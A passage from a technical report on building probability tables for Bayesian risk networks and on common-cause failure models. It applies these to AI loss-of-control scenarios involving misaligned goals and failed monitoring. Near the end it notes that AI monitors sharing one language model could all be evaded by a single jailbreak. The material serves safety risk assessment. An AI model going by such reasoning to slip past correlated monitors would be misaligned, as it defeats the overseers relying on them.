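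| Weighted maximum (all weights 5) | The strongest parent matters most | 0.79 (high) |
| Minimum and maximum mixed 3 to 1 | Only the weakest and strongest parents matter | 0.30 (low) |

The weighted minimum seems the most plausible of these for oversight, because staff can't respond to what they don't see. Its weights control how much a high value on one input can make up for a low value on another. If all the weights are 1, the result is the plain average, 0.63, and as the weights grow, it approaches the plain minimum, 0.1. The weighted maximum would suit a variable such as an attacker's opportunity, if one good route into a network is enough.

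The weights of a minimum are hard to choose by intuition. In a second version of the testing example, experts said that effectiveness would be close to very low with very poor staff who put in a lot of effort, and close to low with very good staff who put in little effort. Fenton and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 3 for staff and 1 for effort, but these give means of 0.3 and 0.5, each about one level too high. Weights of 10 and 3 give 0.17 and 0.30, which match what the experts said.

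All four functions produce a mean between the lowest and highest parent values. So if coverage, skill and speed are all medium, the most likely level of oversight quality is also medium, whatever the weights. This is a serious restriction for layered safeguards, because three mediocre layers may together provide good protection. A modeller may be able to fix this by redefining the levels, for example by calling a layer "high" if it would be good enough in combination with others.

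The method can't represent an outcome that tends toward one extreme or the other. Laitila and Virtanen prove that, when all the variables have the same number of levels, the child's two most likely levels are always next to each other, so a safeguard that either works almost perfectly or fails completely needs a different kind of table. Raising a parent's level must also always push the child in the same direction. Workload doesn't fit this rule, Fenton and colleagues note, because both too much and too little harm concentration. They handle this by adding a variable that records only whether the workload is normal.

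### The probability of the rarest level

The standard deviation describes how precisely the parents determine the child. Experts typically choose it by trying different values until the resulting distribution looks right, which mostly means judging the middle levels. But it also sets the probabilities of the extreme levels. For the operator with high coverage, low skill and medium speed:

| Oversight quality | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
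|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| Low | 9.1% | 20.8% |
| Medium | 65.6% | 38.3% |
| High | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| Very high | 0.4% | 8.3% |

Doubling the standard deviation makes very low oversight about a hundred times as likely, although no expert judged that probability. The increase is smaller with the published algorithm, about fortyfold, because its starting value is higher. Neither setting is extreme, since Laitila and Virtanen use the equivalent of 0.1 as the default for five levels in their later work and treat 0.2 as a large but realistic spread.

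The choice of standard deviation matters if most of the risk comes from the worst level. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 20% under very low oversight and 0.1% otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.11% with the smaller standard deviation and 0.99% with the larger one, a factor of nine.

Neil, Fenton and Tailor (2005) use a similar structure to model bank losses in *Using Bayesian Networks to Model Expected and Unexpected Operational Losses*. They give a bank's internal processes seven levels of effectiveness, each with its own frequency and size of losses. The best level brings an average of one $5,000 loss every two years, and the worst brings 40 losses of $80,000 each a year. The worst level has a probability of only 3% but accounts for about 18% of expected losses. Neil and colleagues entered that 3% directly. If they had calculated it from ranked parents, it would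 have depended on the variance they chose.

A modeller should therefore ask experts directly about the worst level in a few important rows. Adjusting the standard deviation to match their answers may not work, because it also changes the probabilities of the other levels. If experts accept the first column of the table but think very low oversight has a 1% chance, the standard deviation has to rise to about 0.14, which lowers the chance of medium oversight from 66% to 50%. It is better to keep the standard deviation and correct the one entry by hand, which AgenaRisk allows.

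### Tests against real tables

Laitila and Virtanen (2018), in *On Theoretical Principle and Practical Applicability of Ranked Nodes Method*, tested whether the method can reproduce tables that modellers had built for practical use. The test covered 151 tables from 19 applications (Laitila, *Advancing incorporation of expert knowledge into Bayesian networks*). For each table, they searched for the settings that brought the generated table closest to the original. The average fit was good for a large portion of the tables. As with the noisy-MAX fits to medical networks, this is a best case because the search started from the finished table.

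The fit also depended considerably on the user's choices. Laitila and Virtanen varied four of them. Accuracy was affected most by whether one set of weights covers the whole table and whether the levels meet the condition that equal parents produce an equal child. The other two choices were how wide a range of weights and variances the user allows and how many points the algorithm takes from each range.

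A modeller can also split the table by the state of one parent and use a different set of weights for each part. For oversight, one set could apply when coverage is very low and another when it is higher, which takes eight numbers instead of four. This relaxes the assumption that skill and speed each have the same weight at every level of coverage.

### Better ways to set the weights and the spread

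The 2007 method leaves experts to find the weights largely by trial and error. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) replaces this with questions about extreme cases. The expert imagines that one parent is at its lowest level and all the others are at their highest, and names the child's two most likely levels. With a weighted mean, the answer depends almost entirely on one weight. If coverage is very low and the other parents are very high, the mean is 0.9 − 0.8*w*, where *w* is coverage's share of the total weight. An answer of "medium" (0.5) implies that *w* is one half, as in the example above.

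The expert then answers the opposite question, in which only coverage is very high. The mean is now 0.1 + 0.8*w*, so a weight of 0.5 again implies medium oversight. If the expert says "low" instead, the implied weight is 0.25. No single weight then fits both answers, so the modeller needs a function other than the weighted mean.

In Laitila and Virtanen's illustration, success at a work assignment depends on an employee's skill and concentration and the task's difficulty. The answers about low skill imply a weight between 0.38 and 0.50, but those about high skill imply one between 0.14 and 0.25. Their program rejects three of the four functions and keeps the weighted minimum, along with a range of suitable weights. The expert then looks at the resulting distributions and adjusts the weights and the variance.

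For three parents with five levels each, experts consider 11 imagined cases. Five check that when all the parents are at the same level, the child is too, and six concern the extremes. The experts therefore do more work than the method's four numbers suggest, but they only have to say which levels are most likely, which is much easier than stating 500 probabilities.

Other researchers have changed the distribution, because truncating a normal distribution to the range 0 to 1 shifts its average toward the middle of the scale. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the average after truncation is 0.2. A beta distribution can keep the intended average because it already lies between 0 and 1. Fenton and colleagues used beta distributions in an earlier model but abandoned them because the model reasoned badly from effects back to causes. If oversight is very good despite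 very low coverage, for instance, the staff are almost certainly very skilled, but the earlier model did not preserve inferences of this kind. Mascaro and Woodberry proposed a new beta version in 2022.

Using beta distributions does not make the probability of the rarest level less sensitive to the standard deviation. In the oversight example, beta distributions with the same mean and the same two standard deviations give very low oversight a probability of about 0.02% and 5%, a larger gap than before.

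A program can also find the weights and the variance together. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Brazilian software laboratory did this for two models, one for choosing product features and one for choosing screen designs. Experts gave full distributions for rows where the parents had extreme values, and a specialist chose a weighted minimum or maximum for each table. A program then searched for the weights and variance whose results came closest to the experts' answers. Most of the ten tables matched those answers closely.

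The complete ranked-node models did less well. Perkusich and colleagues compared them with experts' expectations in 15 invented scenarios, where the outcome was a low, medium or high overall value. The models matched the experts in all six scenarios expected to have a high value, but in only two of the nine expected to have a low one. The weighted sum algorithm, which calculates a table from a few elicited rows, matched them in 13 of the 15. For each of 16 real features and designs, the ranked-node models' probability of a low value rounded to zero.

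Perkusich and colleagues can't tell whether the experts' answers, the choice of function or the search caused this. The function may be part of the reason, because seven of the ten tables used a weighted maximum, which lets one strong parent raise the result. The same error in a model of AI oversight would hide cases of poor oversight. Modellers should therefore test the finished model on cases where experts expect the worst level, as well as checking that it agrees closely with the elicited rows.

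## Calculating a table from a few elicited rows

With ranked nodes, a computer calculates the whole table from weights and a variance, and experts may not see a finished row until the end. A modeller can instead ask experts to fill in a few complete rows, called anchor rows, and calculate the others from them. Some rules average the anchor rows' probabilities directly, while others fit a curve to each anchor row and average the curves' parameters. Either way, the errors depend heavily on which rows the experts fill in.

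A small part of the loss-of-control table can serve as an example. For highly capable systems with broad access, three yes/no causes remain: a misaligned goal, failed monitoring and a late shutdown. An expert could easily fill in all eight rows, so we can compare each rule's results with the answers the expert would have given.

### The Cain calculator

Cain's *Planning improvements in natural resource management* (2001), a guide for people who plan water projects, introduced one of the most widely used rules. Experts fill in the best row, the worst row, and one row for each way of moving a single parent away from its best state. With three yes/no causes, this makes five rows. The calculator then works out, for each cause, what fraction of the gap between the worst and best rows remains when only that cause is present, and multiplies these fractions:

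$$P = P_{\text{worst}} - (P_{\text{worst}} - P_{\text{best}}) \prod_{i \text{ present}} f_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{P_{\text{worst}} - P_i}{P_{\text{worst}} - P_{\text{best}}},$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of an incident when cause $i$ is the only one present.

Suppose the expert gives a risk of 1% for the safest row and 41% for the worst, a gap of 40 points. With only a misaligned goal, the expert gives 5%, which is 36 points below the worst row, or 0.9 of the gap. With only failed monitoring, the expert gives 2%, which is 39 points below, or 0.975 of the gap. With both present, the calculated risk is 0.9 × 0.975 × 40 = 35.1 points below the worst row, or 41 − 35.1 = 5.9%.

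The fourth column below lists what the expert would have said for every row. The fifth gives the results of this calculation, and the last gives the results if the expert instead fills in the rows next to the worst one.

| Misaligned goal | Monitoring fails | Shutdown too late | Expert's view | Anchors near the safest row | Anchors near the worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1% | elicited | elicited |
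| yes | no | no | 5% | elicited | 7.0% |
| no | yes | no | 2% | elicited | 4.0% |
| no | no | yes | 2% | elicited | 1.8% |
| yes | yes | no | 31% | 5.9% | elicited |
| yes | no | yes | 9% | 5.9% | elicited |
| no | yes | yes | 5% | 3.0% | elicited |
| yes | yes | yes | 41% | elicited | elicited |

The expert thinks a misaligned goal is dangerous mainly when nobody is watching, but the calculator gives that combination 5.9% instead of 31%. The jump in risk doesn't appear in any row with a single cause. It does appear in the worst row, but that row doesn't show which of the three causes produce it. The same problem would arise with the agents described earlier, which lost control mostly when they had both lost their instructions and gained an unsafe tool.

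The error is hard to notice from the model's overall result. If each cause is independently present in one deployment in ten, the overall risk is 1.6% with the calculated table and 1.9% with the expert's own. The two results are close because most deployments have no cause or only one, and the expert filled in those rows directly.

When the anchors are next to the worst row, the modeller multiplies the gap between the safest and worst rows by the fraction that remains after removing each absent cause, then adds the result to the safest row. Removing the late shutdown leaves 30 of the 40 points and restoring monitoring leaves 8, so a misaligned goal alone gets 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 40 = 7%. The largest error is now a doubling, from 2% to 4%, in a low-risk row. Both versions are closely related to the noisy gates. Cain's version becomes a noisy-OR with a leak if the worst row is 100%, and the reversed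 version becomes the multiplying form of noisy-AND if the safest row is zero.

Barons and colleagues tried Cain's version on a table for honeybee abundance with three yes/no parents, which ten experts had filled in completely. The fit was reasonable, but the calculator filled only 6 of the 16 entries, saving little more than a third of the work. The method saves more on larger tables. For the full loss-of-control table, experts need to fill in only the best row, the worst row and six rows with a single change, or 8 of the 48 rows. A modeller who suspects that two causes interact can ask about the row where both are present as a ninth question and compare the answer with the calculated value.

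### The weighted sum algorithm

The rows Cain's method requires can be odd ones, such as a failed shutdown of a system with nothing else wrong. Das avoids this by letting experts choose combinations they find natural. The expert takes one state of one parent, picks the states of the other parents most likely to accompany it, and gives the child's probabilities for that *compatible configuration*. After doing this for every state of every parent, the expert gives each parent a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The algorithm calculates a row as the weighted average of the compatible rows for its parents' states:

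$$P(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, P(x \mid \text{Comp}(y_j)),$$

where $\text{Comp}(y_j)$ is the compatible configuration for parent $j$ in state $y_j$.

The number of elicited rows is at most the total number of the parents' states, which is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 for loss of control. It can be smaller because the same configuration can be used for several parents. In Das's model of a company's efficiency, the expert matches low morale with low training and low managerial expertise, and does the same for each of the other four levels. The expert then fills in five rows instead of 15, and the number would stay at five however many parents the model had.

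Das then calculates the row that experts found confusing, with very high morale, very low training and very poor management. If morale has half the total weight, efficiency has a 40% chance of being very low, a 40% chance of being very high and only a 3% chance of being average. Das thinks the two peaks fairly represent a contradictory situation. Ranked nodes with a weighted mean would make average efficiency the most likely outcome. A distribution with two peaks may suit the all-or-nothing safeguards that ranked nodes can't represent.

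An average cannot exceed its largest input, so the algorithm cannot produce a probability above the highest elicited one. This makes the choice of compatible rows very important for AI risk. In the earlier example with three causes, the weights are 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for monitoring and 0.2 for shutdown.

If failures tend to come together, perhaps because careless developers neglect everything at once, the compatible rows are the safest row and the worst row. A misaligned goal alone then gets 0.5 × 41% + 0.5 × 1% = 21%, about four times the expert's 5%. If failures are rare and independent, everything else probably works when the goal is misaligned, so the expert fills in the safest row and the three rows with a single cause. The worst row is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.5%, less than a tenth of the expert's 41%. The algorithm also replaces the expert's own 5% for a misaligned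 goal alone with 3%, because the average includes the safest row for the two absent causes.

A modeller should always include the worst row among the anchors, even if that combination is unlikely, and check that the finished table reproduces every elicited row.

Das argues that the algorithm imitates expert judgment, but does not test it against known tables, on the grounds that they seldom exist. People often estimate an unfamiliar quantity by starting from a familiar one and adjusting it, and Das uses geometry to show that the weighted average lies between the elicited distributions in a precise sense. The results are therefore plausible guesses at what an expert would say, but they may still be inaccurate. Kahneman and Tversky, who described this habit of adjustment, found that it can lead to systematic errors.

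### Functional interpolation

Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute developed functional interpolation for human reliability analysis, the study of how likely operators are to make dangerous mistakes. Experts fill in every row in which each parent is at its lowest or highest level, and the modeller calculates the rest.

*Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2015), a set of workshop slides, gives an example with two parents. They are the operator's interface, which has four levels, and the complexity of the task, which has three, so the table has 12 rows. The child is the probability of an error, divided into five bands centred on 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%.

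1. Experts fill in the four corner rows, giving a probability for each band.
2. For each corner, the modeller finds the normal distribution that comes closest to the experts' answer. This reduces the row to a mean, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and a standard deviation.
3. The modeller moves in equal steps from corner to corner to get the means and standard deviations of the other eight rows.
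4. Each of these normal distributions is turned back into probabilities for the five bands.

These are the means, with the experts' answers in the corners:

| Task complexity | Very good interface | Nominal | Inadequate | Error-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Nominal | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Very high | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

For example, a nominal interface is a third of the way along the scale, which gives a mean of 2.4 for very low complexity and 3.9 for very high complexity. Nominal complexity is halfway between them, so its mean is about 3.2. The standard deviation, calculated the same way, is 0.52. If each band covers one unit of the scale, there is about a 64% chance that the error probability is moderate, a 25% chance that it is high and a 10% chance that it is low.

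Experts judge every combination of extremes directly, so the method can represent interactions between them. In the example, a very complex task raises the mean by 2.3 with a very good interface but makes almost no difference with an error-forcing one. The method also lets uncertainty vary across the table. The experts' answers have a standard deviation of 0.77 in one corner and 0.32 in another, whereas ranked nodes normally use a single value for the whole table.

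The method requires experts to judge $2^n$ rows for $n$ parents, as Blomaard and colleagues note. For the five causes of loss of control, this is 32 of the 48 rows, which leaves only the 16 with medium capability to calculate. If capability also had only two levels, experts would have to judge every row.

Podofillini and colleagues also acknowledge that "anything goes within the anchors", meaning that nothing checks the assumption of equal steps. The result also depends heavily on the scale. Suppose the risk is 0.01% at low capability and 1% at high capability. The midpoint is 0.1% on the banded scale but about 0.5% on an ordinary percentage scale. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly at medium capability, both estimates are too low.

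### Two rows and a set of weights

EBBN and InterBeta need fewer rows because experts give each parent a weight for its importance. EBBN (Wisse et al., 2008) uses one anchor row per state of the child and one weight per parent, and interpolates linearly between neighboring anchors. For a yes/no incident with five causes, experts give two rows and five weights.

InterBeta, from the Australian company Bayesian Intelligence, needs only the best and worst rows in its simplest form, though users commonly add a weight for each parent. The program fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to each of the two rows. It places every other row at a position $W$ between the worst row (0) and the best row (1), and mixes the parameters accordingly:

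$$\alpha = W \alpha_{\text{best}} + (1 - W)\,\alpha_{\text{worst}}, \qquad \beta = W \beta_{\text{best}} + (1 - W)\,\beta_{\text{worst}}.$$

$W$ is usually an average of the parents' positions. In an example from Barons and colleagues, a household has poor access to shops (0), good food availability (1) and a moderate income (0.5), so with equal weights $W$ is 0.5. The best row has parameters 0.6 and 1.2 and the worst has 1.6 and 0.9, so this household's parameters are halfway between them, at 1.1 and 1.05. The resulting curve is nearly flat, so each of the four levels of food security has a probability of roughly a quarter.

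Equal weights can give poor results. Barons and colleagues tested them on the food-security table that five experts had completed. On average, the experts gave a 22% chance of high food security to a household with low income but good access and availability, and 87% to one with high income and good access but poor availability. With equal weights, InterBeta gave both households 46%, because each has one condition at its worst. Adding a weight for each parent brought the results much closer to the experts' answers. However, Barons and colleagues fitted those weights to the completed tables by computer, so the test assumes that experts can state their own weights perfectly.

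A single set of parent weights also assumes that the parents do not interact. Barons and colleagues suggest that experts can correct the calculated position of individual rows, but a corrected row still has to lie on the path between the two anchors. A row whose distribution is off that path needs its own parameters.

Blomaard and colleagues propose an extension, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one good row and one bad row that they can picture, and the program extrapolates to the extremes. This could help AI experts who have never seen anything like the worst row. But in tests on the honeybee tables, results tended to be more accurate when the chosen rows were further apart, so two familiar, moderate cases are a weak basis for judging an extreme one.

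The table below compares the number of rows for loss of control with the number for the oversight-quality example, which has three parents and a child, each with five levels.

| Method | Loss of control (48 rows) | Oversight quality (125 rows) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cain calculator | 8 | 14 | none |
| Weighted sum | up to 11 | 5 to 15 | one per parent |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 8 | none |
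| EBBN | 2 | 5 | one per parent |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 2 | 2 | one per parent |

Functional interpolation needs the most expert judgments of any method for the first table, but is among the methods that need fewer for the second. The number it needs depends only on the number of parents, so it suits tables with a few parents that each have many levels. AI risk models often have many yes/no parents instead.

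### Tests of interaction and uncertainty

*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks from limited judgment* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) compares five methods: functional interpolation, EBBN, the Cain calculator, ranked nodes, and a method Røed and colleagues developed for offshore oil and gas. It uses two simple human reliability examples to examine how well each method represents strong influences, interactions and differing degrees of uncertainty, and how the number of questions grows with the size of the model.

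The 2015 slides show the set-up of one example, with interface quality, task complexity and time pressure as parents. In the test of a strong influence, the error probability should be high whenever the interface is error-forcing, even if the other two conditions are good. In the test of an interaction, it should be high whenever complexity and time pressure are both high. Averaging reproduces both patterns poorly, because good conditions elsewhere lower the result.

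Functional interpolation had the fewest problems with interactions and with uncertainty that varies across the table. Blomaard and colleagues, summarising the study, say that EBBN, the Cain calculator and Røed's method had difficulty with the combined influence of several factors. Podofillini and colleagues had already found ranked nodes too inflexible to represent strong interactions when modelling 26 incidents, mostly at nuclear plants. Functional interpolation needs only 8 of the 36 rows in the three-parent example. With ten parents, however, it would need 1,024 rows, so its advantage disappears in the large tables where modellers most need help.

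Mkrtchyan and colleagues developed functional interpolation themselves and built the examples to test properties it was designed to have. The result is still credible because it follows from where the anchors are. Drury and colleagues make a similar argument about methods that fill in tables by changing one parent at a time, which can only be right if each parent's influence doesn't depend on the others.

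Blomaard and colleagues reached a different ranking when they rebuilt tables that experts had already completed. The largest table, from a model of polar bear survival, had 72 rows and three parents. They measured how often each method agreed with the experts about the child's most likely level. They also counted how many numbers experts would have to supply, including all four probabilities in each row.

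| Method | Numbers needed | Agreement on the most likely level |
|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 70.8% |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | 76.4% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 56.9% |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 61.1% to 70.8% |

The range for functional interpolation comes from using three different types of curve. The comparison gives InterBeta with weights an advantage, because the computer chose the weights that best fitted the finished table, while functional interpolation has no weights to adjust. But InterBeta with two rows and no weights also matched or beat functional interpolation, so more anchor rows do not guarantee a better table. Adding a middle row to this simplest version of InterBeta lowered its agreement to 66.7%.

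The two studies measured different things. A method can identify the most likely level in most rows and still miss a jump in the few rows where two dangerous conditions occur together. For a catastrophe model, the human reliability tests are more relevant.

### When a good ranking is not enough

The most recent comparison is by Perkusich and colleagues, from the Brazilian software laboratory described earlier. They built each of two models twice, once with the weighted sum algorithm and once with ranked nodes, using the same graph and the same probabilities for variables without parents. For product features, the weighted sum version gave the expected outcome in all 7 scenarios, compared with 4 for ranked nodes. For screen designs, it did so in 6 of 8 scenarios, compared with 4 for ranked nodes.

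The formulas may not account for all of the difference. A facilitator sat with the experts during the weighted sum sessions, and the experts reviewed the finished tables. For ranked nodes, the experts filled in spreadsheets remotely and specialists did the remaining work. The weighted sum sessions took 93 minutes for six tables and 41 minutes for four, but Perkusich and colleagues have no comparable times for ranked nodes. In a 2009 study of software effort with one expert, Baker also found that the weighted sum was more accurate and ranked nodes took less work.

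The two versions mostly ranked the same options highest. Perkusich and colleagues used both to rank seven features and nine designs from real meetings by the probability that each had high value. Both versions put the same three features at the top, and the team had chosen all three. Both also put the team's two chosen designs in first place.

The probabilities behind these rankings were very different. The median total variation distance between the two versions was 0.304 for features and 0.340 for designs. The largest distance was 0.890, for a design that had a 70% chance of high value in one version and a 95% chance of medium value in the other:

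| Design | Version | Low value | Medium value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chosen) | Weighted sum | 21% | 3% | 76% |
| 2 (chosen) | Ranked nodes | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| 6 (rejected) | Weighted sum | 24% | 6% | 70% |
| 6 (rejected) | Ranked nodes | 0% | 95% | 5% |

Suppose the laboratory had a rule against any design with more than a 20% chance of low value. The weighted sum version would rule out eight of the nine designs, including both of the chosen ones, while the ranked-node version would rule out none. The choice of version therefore matters to a team that has to meet such a limit, even though a team that only wanted the best design could have used either.

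A calculated table can rank risks correctly even if every probability is too low, as in the asthma test described earlier, but whether a risk falls below a limit depends on the probability itself. In the first table in this discussion of anchor rows, the Cain calculator creates a tie but never reverses the expert's order for any two of the eight rows. However, if a company allowed deployment only below a 10% risk, a misaligned system with failed monitoring would pass at the calculated 5.9% but fail at the expert's 31%. A modeller can use a calculated table to decide which deployments to examine first, but should ask experts directly about any row that decides whether a deployment meets a limit.

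## Shared causes and correlated errors

If a model treats events as independent when they share a cause, its risk estimate can end up on the wrong side of a limit even if every individual probability is right. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause common to all three, they fail together about eleven times in a thousand.

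### Events, parameters and experts

People use the word "correlation" for three different problems:

- Dependent events: one event changes the probability of another in the same deployment. For example, a power cut that disables monitoring may also disable the shutdown system.
- Correlated parameters: nobody knows the true probabilities, and evidence that raises one estimate should also raise another. If a new AI model writes better malware than expected, it is probably also better at evading detection.
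- Experts who err together: a panel's estimates are all too high or all too low, perhaps because everyone on it has read the same reports.

An example with five attack steps shows how the first two differ. Each step succeeds 80% of the time with a strong AI model and 20% of the time with a weak one, and the odds of either are even. As with the skilled and unskilled attackers described earlier, multiplying the average success rates gives too low a result, in this case 3%. The attacker uses the same AI model throughout, so the correct answer is

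$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8^5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^5 = 16\%.$$

"Even odds" could mean that half of all attackers have the strong model. In 100 attacks, about 16 then succeed, and it is practically certain that at least one does. It could also mean that every attacker will use the next model to be released, and nobody knows yet whether it will be strong or weak. If it is strong, about 33 of 100 attacks succeed, and if it is weak, most likely none do. The average is still about 16, but the chance of at least one success is only 52%. A risk model used to estimate the probability of any catastrophe in a year needs to distinguish these cases.

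Changing the graph does not correct errors that experts share, because those errors are in the numbers they supply. Adding more experts also helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the estimates of $n$ experts reduces the error only as much as averaging those of $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent experts would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts reduce the error as much as about 1.8 independent experts, and adding more can never reduce it further than two independent experts would.

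Eliciting correlations also requires many expert judgments, because each pair of parameters can have its own correlation. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. The original loss-of-control model has 54 parameters, which form 1,431 pairs. Most current AI risk models rest on the assumption that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

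### Which way the error goes

For two events A and B, let $c$ be the amount by which dependence raises the chance that both happen. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)P(B) + c,$$
$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B) - c.$$

The same $c$ appears in both lines with opposite signs. If the events tend to occur together, $c$ is positive, so a model that ignores it understates the chance of both and overstates the chance of at least one. The five attack steps follow the same pattern. Suppose they were five alternative routes into a network, any one of which would be enough:

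| | Treated as independent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps succeed | 3% | 16% |
| At least one of five alternative routes succeeds | 97% | 84% |

The second row is lower than it would be under independence because failures also cluster. An attacker with the weak model fails on all five routes 33% of the time, so extra routes help less than they seem to.

Real models often contain both structures, for example several routes into a network followed by several further steps. The two errors then bias the estimate in opposite directions, and you have to do the calculation to tell which is larger. Negative dependence reverses both errors. For example, if a developer trains a second filter on the attacks that the first one missed, the two will fail together less often than independence implies.

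### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure for the failure of several safeguards together for one shared reason. The most widely known way to model it is the beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failure probability $Q$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from shared causes, which disable the whole group, and the rest is independent. The probability that all $n$ components fail is then approximately

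$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta Q + [(1-\beta) Q]^n.$$

With three safeguards, a failure probability of 0.1 and a beta of 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or 0.0107. The shared part accounts for over nine tenths of it, and additional safeguards do not reduce that part at all:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a beta of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
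| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With a beta of 10%, adding a fourth safeguard cuts the risk by 6%, whereas a company that assumed the safeguards fail independently would expect it to cut the risk by a factor of ten. Halving beta to 5% would lower the risk with three safeguards from 1.07% to 0.59%, so making the existing safeguards more different reduces the risk far more than adding another.

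The beta factor model needs only one extra number, however large the group is, but it relies on a crude assumption. According to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a page of software documentation, the model counts only single failures and the failure of the entire group. It therefore leaves out shared causes that disable two safeguards out of three. For a group of three, the multiple Greek letter model adds a second number, $\gamma$, the fraction of a component's shared failures that disable all three. If $\gamma$ is one half, the chance that all three safeguards fail drops from 1.07% to 0.64%. This model needs $m - 1$ extra numbers for a group of $m$ components.

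The binomial failure rate model instead assumes that shocks hit the whole group and each component then has its own chance of failing. Kelly and Hemphill compared several of these methods on simulated data as sparse as real plant records. The beta factor tended to overstate the risk. The binomial failure rate model did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but it could understate the risk when failures did not follow its assumptions.

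### Where the values come from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at US reactors. Analysts use it to estimate alpha factors, which are simple fractions of recorded events. If $n_k$ is the number of failure events that disabled exactly $k$ components in a group of $m$, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}.$$

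*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Both pumps fail together in 1.07% of failure events, or about one in 93. Each joint event counts as a failure of both pumps, while every other event counts against only one, so about 2% of each pump's failures are shared.

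The fraction depends heavily on the cause. For the same pumps, it is 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat, vibration or debris. It also varies by type of component. Before data on a particular component are included, the estimates for strainers, which catch debris in the water, are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps are about 40% to 70% lower.

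Even these values rest partly on judgment. Analysts have to decide how badly each component was degraded, how close together the failures were and whether they had the same cause. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes several rounds of review, starting with two analysts for each event, but acknowledges that analysts can still interpret the same event differently. New data are also becoming scarcer as reactors become more reliable. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020.

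Engineers without such records use checklists. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, they score a design on matters such as physical separation, diversity of equipment and staff training. The score gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for control logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Beta factors for Britain's gas-cooled reactors have normally come from a similar scoring scheme, the Unified Partial Method, according to Rowlands and El-Shanawany in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*.

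A checklist is the more realistic option for AI, since nobody keeps a database of joint safeguard failures, but modelers should not copy the nuclear values. The NRC describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Three AI monitors built on the same language model, with similar training data and instructions, are alike in nearly all of these respects, and one well-designed jailbreak might get past all of them. If each monitor fails 10% of the time and half of those failures are shared, the chance that all three fail is 5%, fifty times the estimate that assumes independence.

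A beta factor is meant for shared causes that nobody can list in advance. If monitoring and shutdown both run on the same server, the modeller already knows the shared cause and should draw the server in the graph. Ma, Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems in reactors. They treat two redundant copies of a program failing together as an ordinary common-cause failure, but if one digital system operates several pumps, they say the model should include that connection explicitly.

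### Adding a common parent

The natural way to represent a known shared cause is to make it a parent of everything it affects. For the five attack steps, the parent is whether the AI model is strong or weak. The network then needs 11 probabilities, one for the parent and two for each step. Treating the steps as independent would require 5, and listing every combination of outcomes would require 31. Experts can also understand the questions easily, because "how often would this step succeed with a strong model?" is more natural than a question about a correlation.

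The beta factor is a special case of this structure in which the parent is "a shared failure occurs". If one occurs, every safeguard is certain to fail, so experts don't have to estimate the entries for that case.

A yes/no common parent reduces the number of parameters only when a group has four or more safeguards. With three safeguards, the network needs 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 parameters, as many as a full list of probabilities for the eight combinations. With four, it needs 9 parameters instead of 15.

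The structure also assumes that the parent accounts for all of the dependence between steps. If strong AI models differ in how persistently they pursue a task, success at one step is evidence that a model is persistent and therefore more likely to succeed at the next. The true probability of a successful attack would then be somewhat higher than 16%.

### Copulas and rank correlations

Sometimes experts believe that two quantities move together but can't say why. A copula can represent this without naming a cause. It is a function $C$ that joins separate distributions into one:

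$$P(X_1 \le x_1, \dots, X_n \le x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big),$$

where $F_i(x_i)$ is the probability that $X_i$ is at most $x_i$. The modeller can therefore keep each expert estimate as it is and add the dependence afterwards. With the most common type, the normal copula, a simulation works as follows:

1. Draw one value per parameter from normal distributions with the chosen correlations.
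2. Convert each value to its percentile.
3. Take the value at that percentile of the parameter's own distribution.

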